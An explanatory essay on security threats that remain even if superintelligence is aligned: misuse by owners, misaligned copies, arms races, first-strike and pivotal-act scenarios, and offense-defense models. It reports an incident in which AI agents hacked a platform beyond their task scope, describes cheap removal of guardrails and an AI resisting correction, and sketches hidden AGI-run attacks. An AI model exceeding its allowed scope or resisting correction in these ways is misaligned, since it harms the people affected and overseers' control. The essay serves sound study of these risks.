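# Security and defense after aligned superintelligence

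## What successful alignment would leave unsolved

AI alignment is research that tries to make artificial intelligence do what people intend. It grew out of the worry that a very capable system with the wrong goals could escape human control. Some people who share this worry think AI development should go ahead only if alignment is solved. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, wants development to stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes this position in order to dispute it. If somebody does solve the problem, and AI reliably does what its makers intend, who can still do harm with it, or in spite of it?

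The question matters most for AI far stronger than any now in use. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as humans across most cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at nearly all of it. In the opening essay of a 2025 series on solving alignment, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith adds that a system can meet this definition of superintelligence and still be far less capable than a machine could be. The first superintelligence may therefore soon face a more capable one.

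### Obedience and good values

"Alignment" can mean two different things. Under intent alignment, the AI tries to do what the person or body in charge of it wants. Under value alignment, it acts on good values of its own and can refuse harmful orders.

If an owner orders a superintelligence to shut down a neighboring country's power grid in midwinter, an intent-aligned system will obey. By Carlsmith's definitions, it has not "gone rogue", because the person in charge intended the result. The same is true of an AI general that conquers a neighbor on a dictator's orders. A value-aligned system would refuse, but its owner would then have a strong motive to retrain it or find a more compliant one. Everyone else would have to live with a machine that can overrule the people who run it, and if its values contain a mistake, it may resist correction as firmly as it resisted the order to attack.

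Companies train today's commercial chatbots to follow some instructions and refuse others. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that such ideals trade off against each other, depending on which danger one has in mind.

### Four sources of threat

The most obvious danger is that people who own obedient AI could use it to hurt or dominate others. A single owner with a monopoly could do this, and so could one of many owners, since a large group will probably include someone malicious.

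Bad training, tampering, or theft followed by retraining can also produce misaligned copies, which are AI instances that pursue goals their owner did not intend. One developer's success at alignment does not fix another developer's system. Carlsmith acknowledges that by the time someone solves alignment, a rogue AI may already be loose, or the careful developer may have too small a share of the world's power to matter.

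Rival states are dangerous to each other even when their machines obey perfectly and neither government plans to attack. Whoever controls the systems that protect against these dangers also becomes a threat, because a force that can stop every attacker may be impossible to stop, even if it stages a coup. The treaty proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) warns that aligned superintelligence in particular could concentrate power to an extreme degree.

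These categories overlap. A stolen model that obeys the thief who retrained it is misaligned from its maker's point of view. *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (Ngo, 2024) proposes replacing the usual split between misuse by humans and misalignment of machines with the idea of a "misaligned coalition" of humans and AIs trying to grab power illegitimately, whichever of them is in charge. It keeps the distinction between small and large actors, which is useful when assessing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Fear of terrorists with bioweapons is an argument against such models, but fear of state bioweapons programs can be an argument for them, because those states will have the AI anyway and open models may help everyone else defend themselves.

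### The offense-defense balance and the security dilemma

Whether anyone can hold these threats off depends in part on the offense-defense balance, meaning how easy attack is relative to defense, for a given kind of conflict and given actors. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, offered a test in dollars. When the other side spends a dollar on forces that could attack, does it take more or less than a dollar of defensive forces to offset them? If much less, the conflict is defense-dominant; if much more, offense-dominant. Jervis kept apart a second question, whether it pays to strike first with the forces one already has. The answer to the dollar question mainly affects arms races, and the answer about striking first affects how quickly a crisis turns into a war. (Later theorists have built formal measures of the balance.)

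The First World War is Jervis's example of a defense-dominant conflict. Trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage, and the armies deadlocked. Almost nobody in power had expected this, even though the technology already existed. Statesmen had watched Bismarck win short, cheap wars by attacking, so they assumed attackers would have the advantage again and felt pressed to move first.

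It is even harder to predict whether AI will favor offense or defense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of tools that detect software vulnerabilities, which help attackers find holes and defenders patch them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also points out that defense may fall behind at first, even against a technology where it would eventually win.

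In a security dilemma, steps one actor takes for its own safety make others less safe. Britain once needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open. The same ships could raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies, so Jervis concludes that the fleet was an instrument of coercion whether or not Britain meant it as one. The dilemma eases when defense has the advantage or when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, because a state can then protect itself without alarming its neighbors.

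Intent alignment would not calm a state that fears a rival's government, because an AI that faithfully carries out that government's orders gives the state more to fear. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that outsiders cannot count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that measurements of its capabilities are imprecise. They argue that a government that saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself might risk even nuclear war to avoid falling decisively behind. They also give reasons to doubt that a government would go that far. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and the two front-runners, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from superintelligence.

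### Nielsen on power and control

In *ASI existential risk*, the text of an April 2025 talk, Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that the main danger is the power superintelligence confers, whoever or whatever wields it, and that the debate has focused on the wrong one.

Nielsen's talk opens with a doomsday cultist who asks a superintelligence for a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. Nielsen argues that an aligned system's refusal would depend on guardrails, which plenty of people will not want. Militaries and many open-source groups are unlikely to accept them. Existing guardrails can also be removed cheaply. The biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues spent a few hundred dollars on further training of an open-weight model and made it far more helpful with pandemic agents. Nielsen also argues that the unrestricted system is always easier to build, because understanding reality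 as deeply as possible is a clear target, while guardrails depend on social agreement that keeps shifting. That understanding can be used for both good and harm, as when quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and nuclear weapons.

How much this matters depends on whether there is a cheap, easily made technology that could kill most of humanity, which nobody knows. Nielsen calls such a technology a "recipe for ruin" and admits that no one has found one. The nearest everyday analogue is fire, which anybody can start for free. Nielsen cites an estimate that the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion to fire, or roughly five dollars of protection for each dollar of damage. A society can sustain that ratio, but not one a thousand times worse.

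Nielsen also claims that alignment research makes things worse by bringing superintelligence closer. The evidence is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. RLHF made ChatGPT polite enough to become a mass product, which helped set off the current AI race. Nielsen thinks many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have probably made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, but hopes to be wrong.

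This part of the case is weaker because it bases a general rule on one product launch. Nielsen also holds that the market will always supply plenty of alignment work. If so, one researcher quitting would slow things down very little. These weaknesses do not affect the argument about spreading power, which requires that several parties obtain superintelligence, that at least one of them discard the guardrails, and that the resulting attack be hard to stop.

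### Alignment techniques in the wrong hands

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) raises a related worry by examining the techniques themselves. It uses "AGI" for systems superior to humans in virtually every cognitive capacity, so its argument is about superintelligence. A misaligned system of that kind might seize power for itself, while an aligned one gives its controllers the means to subjugate everyone else. Alignment is close to a precondition for the worst misuse, because a would-be dictator cannot carry out a long plan through a system that is pursuing other goals.

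They do not think this follows from the meaning of "aligned". Every aligned system has a target, the group whose goals it shares. If the target is a government, everyone outside it is exposed, but if the target includes every being whose interests count morally, nobody is outside it and the argument from meaning alone fails.

The same methods work for any target. RLHF will instill whatever the raters prefer. Constitutional AI replaces most of those ratings with feedback that another model generates from written principles, and its developers at Anthropic conceded that this makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". Representation engineering alters a model's internal activations and can make it more or less honest. A little further training can overwrite a model's refusals. Safety researchers also value corrigibility, meaning that people can correct or shut down a system, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum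 and Dung observe that people can also repurpose such a system.

Some governments already use these methods for their own ends. China's internet regulator reportedely requires companies to prepare between 5,000 and 10,000 prompts that their models must decline, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party (Ball and Hackemann, 2026, *Position*). Western companies use similar refusal training to block requests for bomb-making instructions. The case supports the claim that the methods are neutral, but it does not test the claim about catastrophe, because censorship is much less severe than conquest.

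Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe the tradeoff between preventing takeover and preventing misuse as speculative, and they base it on only a few techniques. They also see ways around it. Research on robustness can help keep a model's behavior stable under attack without making the model easier to steer toward new goals. Slowing the race between companies or states should reduce the risk of both takeover and misuse.

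### Would good values be enough?

Many of the problems above would disappear if superintelligence had good values and could not be talked or trained out of them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung grant that a superhuman agent determined to resist misuse should mostly succeed. Both the cultist and the dictator would then fail. Such a system could also work on the remaining problems. For Carlsmith, the main benefit is "safe, superintelligent help" with the transition to advanced AI, including better governance and protection from careless developers. On this view, the fact that humans haven't solved these problems yet is little evidence that they can't be solved, and Nielsen's talk doesn't refute this.

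Some philosophers have suggested that a superintelligence would adopt, on its own, the values that impartial and ideally rational people would hold. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes both that intelligent minds converge on the same moral insights, which philosophers dispute, and that a mind that understands what is right will do it. They expect states to demand AI that serves their own interests. Someone would also have to pay for an AI that may refuse to obey its buyer, and militaries seem the least likely to do so.

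An AI also has to recognize harm before it can refuse to contribute to it. Großmann imagines hackers stuck on an unfamiliar system who ask an AI to explain its architecture, interpret some logs and adapt a piece of code. Each request is permissible on its own, but together they make the break-in possible. Großmann cites a game-theoretic model by Mattsson and colleagues in which an AI that cannot tell benign users from malicious ones cannot fully help the benign users without also helping the malicious ones. A superintelligence would presumably be much better at telling them apart, but no one knows how much better.

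Some hope instead that a single benevolent system will come to dominate the world. Writers on AI call such a dominant system a singleton. The safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued to Nielsen that if a singleton is coming anyway, then alignment is the goal after all. Nielsen replied that it remains a subsidiary goal, and that alignment work may have made a singleton less likely while bringing it closer. Byrnes has the stronger argument on the narrow point, because with one system in charge there are no rivals, dangerous capabilities don't spread, and everything depends on what that system values. But this replaces four threats with the single enormous risk that the protector has the wrong values, and other states would have to let someone take that risk without intervening.

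### What kind of evidence exists

No one has built a superintelligence, so all the evidence is indirect. Most of it consists of arguments, and an argument is only as strong as its weakest premise. Formal models like Mattsson's have explicit premises, but their conclusions hold only where those premises do. The historical evidence comes from real arms races and wars, but all of them were among humans. One of the clearer lessons, from 1914, is that informed people can badly misjudge the offense-defense balance.

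Incidents with weaker AI are the newest evidence, but they are easy to misinterpret. In 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and called it a misalignment incident. Großmann recounts that one agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". Because this was a failure of alignment, it is evidence about what misaligned copies might do, but hardly any about what people would do with machines that obey them.

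Experiments on groups of AI agents are more relevant. Shen and colleagues, whose work Großmann also reports, used models trained to follow the written principles that Anthropic sets for its Claude models. Organizations of several such agents met business goals more effectively than single agents did, but scored worse on ethics. Nobody had shown that the individual agents were fully aligned, so the experiment cannot settle whether fully aligned agents would behave the same way.

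Nielsen compares the state of knowledge to climate science in the early twentieth century, when Arrhenius and Angstrom trusted different toy models and reached opposite conclusions about whether humans could warm the planet. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s.

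## Many owners of obedient AI

Seth Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, describes how the spread of power that worries Nielsen could lead to disaster even if every machine does exactly what its owner wants. Herd works on alignment and thinks people can solve it, at least in the sense of intent alignment. The argument has four steps:

1. The first AGIs follow their owners' orders.
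2. No owner performs a pivotal act, which is a single large action that stops others from building dangerous AI.
3. AGI spreads to more and more owners and becomes able to improve itself without human help.
4. Sooner or later, one owner tells an AGI to hide, build up its own industry, and strike before anybody else does.

Herd expects this to end in extinction or permanent dystopia, and asked readers to find the mistake.

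### From obedience to a first strike

Herd expects obedient AI because the people who run AI projects like power and prefer their own values to the combined values of humanity. Obedience is probably also easier to build, since an owner can correct an obedient system when something goes wrong.

The second step is less obvious, because a leader who foresaw the rest would have every reason to act. The usual example of a pivotal act from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is to "burn all GPUs", which would destroy the chips that companies use to train AI. Herd doubts that early AGI could do anything so clean. It would have to hack into rival projects and then monitor the world for new ones, and the attempt could fail or escalate to nuclear war. The people in charge might also lack the nerve. One commenter on Herd's essay added that a pivotal act is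 illegal, and that the United States did not block the Soviet atomic project, although doing so could arguably have kept the world under a single dominant power.

Other people's AIs would be watching the existing economy, so the attack in the fourth step starts outside it. The owner's AGI sets up self-copying factories underground or even away from Earth, and uses them to make itself smarter and to design weapons until it has one that will work. Herd's examples include drone strikes on rival data centers, faked messages that trigger a nuclear exchange, and making the sun explode. Herd thinks surprise favors the attacker, because setting off an explosion is easier than stopping one.

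Herd compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma that many players play only once. In such a dilemma, whatever the others do, each player gains by attacking, although everyone would be better off if nobody attacked. Players who meet repeatedly can punish an attacker in the next round, but a successful first strike leaves no next round.

The comparison does not fit every owner. A government that prefers lasting peace to ruling over wreckage is in what game theorists call a stag hunt, and will attack only if it expects someone else to. Reassurance can keep the peace in a stag hunt, but it is harder to give when even one owner wants to win. Herd came to see this as the biggest problem. Decent owners will hesitate to risk mass destruction or turn the moon into a weapons factory, so the worst owner is likely to move first and control what follows.

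Two days after publishing the argument, Herd revised it. He wrote that the danger now looked so obvious that the first groups with AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act after all, even a risky one. He also concluded that the world could survive for a while with a handful of superintelligences under a few governments, but not indefinitely unless the machines found ways to cooperate that no human has thought of.

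### Nine owners or a thousand

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and Herd notes that the world has survived their standoff so far, but he worries about larger numbers of superintelligence owners. To see why, suppose each owner has a 0.1% chance of launching an attack in any year, independently of the others. With n owners over t years, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.999^(n × t). For nine owners, that is about 0.9% in one year and about 36% over 50 years. For 1,000 owners, it is about 63% in one year.

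The 0.1% figure is arbitrary, and nobody knows the real one. But the formula does show that for a group of 1,000 owners to face the same danger as the nine, each owner would have to be about 111 times less likely to attack.

The calculation also treats the owners' decisions as independent, which they would not be. If the same crisis led all of them to attack or all of them to hold back, the yearly risk would stay at 0.1% however many owners there were. But one owner's preparations could also frighten others into attacking, which would make the risk grow faster than calculated.

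It leaves out defense and deterrence, which might make each owner much less likely to attack. If defenders stopped 99 attacks in 100, the chance of a successful attack from 1,000 owners would be about 1% in a year and 39% over 50 years. Those 1,000 owners would be about as dangerous as nine owners with no defense against them. Whether that is good enough depends on whether a successful attack causes a blackout or uses what Nielsen calls a recipe for ruin.

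### How fast capability spreads

The number of owners depends on how quickly others catch up with the leader. The available measurements come from today's AI.

Open-weight models matter most here because anyone with enough computing power can become an owner. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long after a publicly available proprietary model each leading open-weight model reached the same score, using an index that keeps a common scale over time. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag has been fairly short for years. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025.

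Other measurements mostly give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index of general capability. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Alexander Barry measures the lag in cybersecurity, which is closer to what an attacker would need. *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot look up. The private tests are probably the better guide to how a model would handle an unfamiliar problem. Raschka also points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

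Prices are falling quickly too. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has dropped about 13-fold a year over the past five years. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004 a question. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to less than 5-fold a year two years later.

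Roodman and Bye caution that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. One reader objected that open-ended work also requires retries, checking and human approval, which probably get cheaper more slowly. Running a military campaign or a covert factory is open-ended work, so the cost of an attack may fall by much less than 13-fold a year.

Cheaper AI helps the leaders as well as the followers. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) model how this works for training costs. They write a model's performance as p = f_a(f_h(i)), where i is the money a developer spends on computing, f_h converts money into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Better hardware raises f_h and better algorithms raise f_a, so a fixed level of performance costs less. Pilz and colleagues call this the access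 effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A fixed budget also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect, so the biggest spenders can stay ahead while everyone else reaches the level those spenders had before.

This weakens the link between Herd's third and fourth steps. By the time a thousandth owner has AI that can break into today's power grids, the leaders will have had it for months and may have used it to fix the grids. Pilz and colleagues recommend using the interval this way, but they warn that it may not help in fields like biotechnology, where attack may be so much easier than defense that a better model cannot make up the difference. The interval also disappears if a leader publishes its best model's parameters, because others can then run the model without training their own,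 and nobody can take the parameters back.

How much protection a lag of several months gives depends on the pace of progress. If AI improves slowly, a leader three months ahead has only a slightly better system. If the leader's AI is redesigning itself every week, a three-month lead could be enough for a pivotal act or for the leader's own first strike.

### Tyre's conditions for preemption

Even if many owners have comparable AI, they need to strike first only if they cannot safely wait and defend themselves. Eli Tyre's *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* gives three conditions under which waiting would fail. Tyre is mainly thinking of misaligned superintelligence, but the analysis also covers AI that attacks on its owner's orders.

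- **Offense dominance.** If building defenses is as easy as building weapons, owners can protect themselves without attacking anyone.
- **Intelligence outweighs material resources.** Tyre imagines two AIs fighting with fleets of drones, one with a "smartness" of 100 and the other of 150. How many extra drones does the weaker AI need to make up the difference? If a modest number is enough, a large coalition can hold off a smarter attacker. If no realistic number is enough, facing even a slightly smarter opponent is hopeless.
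- **Low start-up costs.** Nuclear weapons are strongly offense-dominant, but they require scarce uranium and complicated industry, so governments have been able to keep the number of nuclear powers to about nine. Tyre thinks there would be little hope of this if anyone could make a nuclear explosion by running a current through metal between two sheets of glass.

Tyre does not require all three conditions. Preemption looks necessary if attackers can cheaply or quietly develop a kind of attack that either favors offense over defense or is won by the more intelligent side. Otherwise, many roughly aligned AIs might keep order by jointly punishing any attacker, as long as the strongest is not far ahead of the rest and they do not collude.

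AI could itself make it easier to start building weapons. *AI and Cheap Weapons* distinguishes between weapons that are hard to make because few people know how and those that are hard to make because they need rare materials or large factories. AI can supply missing expertise, which makes biological, chemical and cyber weapons more accessible. It helps much less with nuclear weapons, because making them still requires material such as enriched uranium.

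If the condition about intelligence holds, latecomers with older models become less of a threat, which Tyre does not emphasize. When small differences in intelligence decide conflicts, the owner with the smartest AI has the advantage, and that will usually be a leading company or government rather than the thousandth owner. But the few leaders become more of a threat to each other and to everyone else.

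### The weakest front

Tyre thinks the conditions probably do hold, because the attacker chooses where to attack. A defender has to be ready on every front, but an attacker needs only one where offense has the advantage. Similarly, a smarter but poorer AI can choose a contest that rewards intelligence, perhaps the stock market, and use the winnings to become rich enough for the others. Tyre adds that new technology keeps opening new fronts, so an owner who is safe today may not be safe after the next generation of AI.

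A reader offered the war in Ukraine as a counterexample to Tyre. Russia could choose among many ways of attacking, so if choosing the front were such an advantage, it should have crushed Ukraine easily, but it could not. The reader also pointed out that winning on one front may not decide a war. In the First World War, German submarines came close to cutting off Allied shipping in the Atlantic, and Germany still lost.

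Tyre replies that Russia wanted to take Ukraine, and could have used nuclear weapons if it had wanted to annihilate the country instead. History may also be a misleading sample, because wars in which one side has an overwhelming advantage are short or never happen, so people tend to remember the evenly matched ones. Tyre remains unsure what to make of the objection.

The reply about Russia's aims narrows the weakest-front argument more than Tyre acknowledges. A conqueror needs a front where victory leaves something worth ruling, and there may be few of those, while someone who only wants to destroy has many more to choose from. The argument is therefore strongest for Nielsen's doomsday cultist and for an owner who would accept almost any amount of damage to win. Herd's attacker is the second kind, willing to "reboot a new civilization" if nothing better is available. Most governments have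 wanted more than that from their wars, which is some reason to expect fewer first strikes from them than military advantage alone would predict.

### Replies to Herd

One commenter on Herd's essay saw a contradiction between the second and fourth steps. The commenter argued that if the first owner to attack wins, a pivotal act should work too, because winning means stopping all rivals. If a pivotal act is too hard, an attacker can't keep new rivals from appearing either. Herd agreed that the same capabilities serve both purposes, but replied that a pivotal act could succeed and still be bloody, so careful owners would put it off until somebody worse did it.

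This only partly rescues the argument, which now shows that scruples and fear make decent owners slower than ruthless ones, but not that pivotal acts are infeasible. That may be true, but it is a claim about people, and a government convinced that its survival was at stake might act quickly. Another commenter noted that preventing rivals for the foreseeable future may be much easier than controlling the world forever. Preventing rivals could be enough for a decent owner, while a would-be dictator needs permanent control.

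Several readers doubted that the attacker could win, because everyone else would also have AGI and, together, far more resources. Herd answered that an attacker who can hide can grow exponentially. One commenter then pointed out that the defenders can also grow exponentially.

Growth rates therefore matter a great deal. Suppose the defenders start with 1,000 times the attacker's resources. If both sides double at the same pace, the ratio never changes. If the attacker doubles every year and the defenders every two years, the attacker needs about 20 years to catch up, and has to stay hidden for most of that time. If the attacker doubles every month and the defenders every two months, it takes about 20 months. Herd expects the attacker to grow faster because other owners will be reluctant to devote everything to military production. Even so, the attacker has to build an enormous industry without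 anyone noticing, or find a weapon so effective that catching up is unnecessary. When pressed, Herd conceded that the true balance is unknown.

Hiding may also be difficult at the start. Another commenter expected early AGI to improve itself mainly by helping with research and planning new training runs. That takes either a large cluster of commercial chips, which is hard to keep secret, or extremely precise manufacturing, which humans find very difficult. Herd accepted that the scenario can't happen until there are roughly human-level robots, which he expected within ten years. He still worried that a quiet period would make people complacent, so that AGI would already be widespread by the time it became dangerous.

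A more hopeful reply is that every owner will have superhuman advice. An obedient AI that foresees disaster should warn its owner, unless told to be quiet. If an all-out struggle would be ruinous and cooperation would leave the typical owner better off, the AIs should all recommend cooperation. Herd was not sure that cooperation would be better for owners. Even if it would be better for the typical owner, the danger comes from the least typical one. Good advice can correct a mistake about the consequences of a war, but it will not dissuade an owner who understands the consequences and wants them anyway.

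Superintelligence should also make the world much richer, and owners who expect a good share of that wealth have less reason to gamble on a war. Herd agreed that sharing the gains would reduce the urge to strike first. He thought it might also stabilize relations among a few owners, who could then jointly stop the spread to others. He did not think sharing would work once AGI reached "teenagers and other malcontents". The replies are much more convincing for a handful of governments than for thousands of private owners, which fits Herd's later conclusion.

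### Critch against planning a pivotal act

If the number of owners matters so much, the first owner has a strong reason to keep it small, by force if necessary. *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (Critch, 2022) argues against AI companies planning to do this. Critch had met at least a dozen people who seriously believed that the first company with safe AGI should use it to shut down every other AGI project. The methods could include destroying rivals' data, sending tiny robots to wreck their hardware, running mass media campaigns against them, or making threats.

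Critch accepts that AGI could cause human extinction and that, if the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system. But it does not follow that the leading company has to stop the other projects itself. On the way to AGI, a company will probably develop other capabilities that influential outsiders had not thought possible. It can demonstrate these to them, and they can then help to regulate the technology.

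Critch also thinks the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. A company that intends to attack its competitors has to hire people who can tolerate that, and they will find it hard to work with other institutions or to trust each other. Employees leave, and word of the plan spreads. Competitors then have reason to fear for their property and even their safety, so they race harder and take more risks. If the company gets AGI first, its staff will feel pressure to use it quickly before someone stops them. This is a security dilemma among companies, because a plan to protect the world looks to outsiders much like a plan to take it over.

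Critch thinks humanity should develop tools to disable AI hardware in an emergency, for instance if an AGI has leaked onto the internet or an irresponsible nation is building one unsafely. But he objects to AI companies being the ones who plan to build and use these tools.

The main reply is that Critch's alternative needs institutions that will listen. One commenter wrote that people who favor pivotal acts are "much more pessimistic" about persuading global institutions to act, rather than making a logical mistake. Telling them that this is a job for the United Nations doesn't help if they can't make the United Nations care. Another commenter questioned whether other projects have to stop. A leading project with safe AI could distribute vaccines, help rivals reach compromises, and shut down only those AIs that tried to harm many people. This would violate far fewer norms than attacking every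 project in advance. It works only if defenders can react in time, so it still matters whether offense wins.

Critch's point about fear applies to Herd's essay too. Herd hopes that people will work harder to avoid the scenario if more of them find it plausible. But a leader who believes that the first to strike wins, and that someone worse will strike soon, has a reason to strike now. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether leaders see a credible way to work together to stop the spread.

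Herd prefers such a joint effort. The first governments with AGI would declare a moratorium on further development, share the benefits widely to win others over, and enforce the ban with their AGI, perhaps through worldwide surveillance by cooperating AIs. They would then use the time to work out how to build AI with good values. In a later draft comment on US AI policy, Herd suggested that governments might slow AGI's spread if they recognized its importance for national security early enough, and that this was more plausible if the United States worked with China than if it acted alone.

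## How the balance shifts as both sides invest more

Herd's first strike and Tyre's case for preemption both depend on attack being easier than defense. Jervis's dollar test measures this by how many dollars of defense it takes to offset each dollar of attack. Superintelligence would give both sides far more money, weapons and expert labor, and the ratio could change as they spend more.

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) used simple models to study how the balance shifts as both sides invest more. In their models of ground invasion and hacking, increased investment by both sides helps attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high. If AI follows the same pattern, a dangerous early period could give way to a much safer one.

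### Two measures of the balance

Economists who study conflict use a contest success function, F(A, D), which gives the success an attacker can expect when the attacker invests A and the defender invests D. Investment can mean dollars, soldiers or hours spent looking for software flaws. Success can mean the amount of land captured, or whether the attacker wins.

Earlier writers expressed the balance as a single ratio. Sean Lynn-Jones wrote that if it takes $3 million of forces to defeat $1 million of defenses, the balance is 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that this assumes $6 million of forces would defeat $2 million of defenses, which may be false. They let the ratio vary with the size of the defender's investment and define two measures.

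The first measure, ratio-for-success, is the defender's investment divided by the smallest attacker investment that achieves a fixed level of success S*: D / min{A : F(A, D) = S*}. The second, success-from-a-ratio, is the attacker's success when the defender invests a fixed multiple R* of what the attacker does: F(D/R*, D). A higher value of either measure means an easier attack, so growth favors offense if the value rises as D grows and defense if it falls.

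### Gaps in the line

In the invasion model, the attacker might strike at any of several points along a front. The defender does not know where, so it spreads its forces evenly. The attacker concentrates its forces at a few points, up to the density at which troops start to get in each other's way. Defenders fight from cover, so the attacker loses more than one unit for every unit it wears down.

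Garfinkel and Dafoe plot a case with ten points to attack, where one unit is the most force that can fit at a point and the attacker loses two units for each defending unit it meets. The defender spreads its forces evenly. If each side has one unit, the attacker sends all of it to one point, meets 0.1 units there, loses 0.2 and gets 0.8 through. With two or three units each, 1.2 get through. With four, 0.8 get through, and with five, none do, because the defender then has half a unit at every point, which is enough to stop the one unit the attacker can fit there.

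The early rise comes from gap exploitation, in which the attacker concentrates on thinly defended points. Once the defender covers so much of the front that no such points remain, defensive saturation causes the later fall. Garfinkel and Dafoe add two conditions: an attack must fail at any fully covered point, and the attack as a whole must fail if it fails at every point but succeed to some degree if it gets through anywhere. Together, the four conditions guarantee the pattern, though it could also arise without them.

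Garfinkel and Dafoe's historical example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built along part of its eastern border before the Second World War. The line did not cover the border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and the German invasion plan exploited this gap. They think the war might have gone noticeably better for the defenders if both countries had spent twice as much. Germany had the same problem when it was defending against the Normandy landings. A long Allied disinformation campaign forced Germany to spread its troops over many possible landing sites. With far larger armies on both sides, it could have held all of them.

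The model is crude, but the pattern does not seem to depend on its simplifications. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the pattern still holds when they allow for reinforcements and more realistic losses. Stephen Biddle and colleagues also found it in a model with several dozen parameters.

### Ten software flaws

The hacking model concerns zero days, software flaws that an attacker knows about but the developers and users do not. A system has N flaws, both sides search for them at random, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. If the attacker puts in A units of effort and the defender puts in D, the attacker can expect to hold A × (N − D)/N zero days, until one side has found every flaw. With ten flaws and equal effort, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero days at one unit of effort each, 2.5 at five units, 0.9 again at nine, and none at ten.

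The other measure changes in the same way. An attacker who wants one zero day needs about 1.1 units against a defender who invests one unit, and only two units against a defender who invests five. If the defender invests nine, the attacker has to find all ten flaws to be confident of having the one the defender missed.

In a simplified example that is not from the paper, a system has ten flaws, an attacker needs only one that the defender has missed, and each side finds each flaw independently with probability p. The chance that the attacker finds a given flaw and the defender misses it is p(1 − p). The chance that this happens for at least one of the ten flaws is therefore 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^10.

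| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker holds at least one, if the defender does not search | Attacker holds at least one, if both search | Average number held, if both search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 10% | 65% | 61% | 0.9 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 94% | 2.5 |
| 90% | nearly 100% | 61% | 0.9 |
| 99% | nearly 100% | 9.5% | 0.1 |

The averages in the last column match the paper's formula. The attacker's chance of having at least one zero day also rises and then falls, but it stays high for longer. When both sides go from finding half the flaws to finding 90%, the average number of zero days drops by almost two-thirds, while the attacker's chance of having at least one only drops from 94% to 61%. Conditions therefore favor an attacker who needs only one zero day for longer than the paper's count suggests.

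When both sides invest little, defensive searching lowers the attacker's chance of success only from 9.6% to 9.5%, because the two sides rarely find the same flaw. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that real defenders were in roughly this position, and that more investment would strongly favor attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe agree about low levels of investment but not about high ones.

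The number of flaws in a system also matters. If a system has 10,000 flaws and each side finds 99% of them, the attacker will still have about 99 zero days on average. Both sides would have to find about 99.999% to bring the attacker's chance of having any down to 10%. The attacker will have fewer zero days if the two sides tend to find the same flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe think automated tools might make more common. If both sides ran an identical tool that always found identical flaws, the attacker would have no zero days.

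### Missiles and drones

Saturation is plausible for a trench line or a fixed piece of software, but Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that it applies to missile defense. They use a model by Alan Washburn and Moshe Kress in which a warship fires D interceptors, spread evenly over A incoming missiles. If each interceptor has a chance P of hitting its missile, and each surviving missile has a chance Q of hitting the ship, the expected number of hits on the ship is Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A).

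Suppose interceptors work 90% of the time, every surviving missile hits, and the ship fires one interceptor per missile. Ten missiles then produce one hit on average, and 1,000 missiles produce 100. Two interceptors per missile would cut the 100 hits to 10, so the ship can protect itself by adding interceptors faster than the attacker adds missiles. But if both increase at the same pace, the number of hits keeps growing. The defender could prevent this only by firing enough interceptors to block every path to the ship, and long before that the interceptors would start getting in each other's way and destroying each other.

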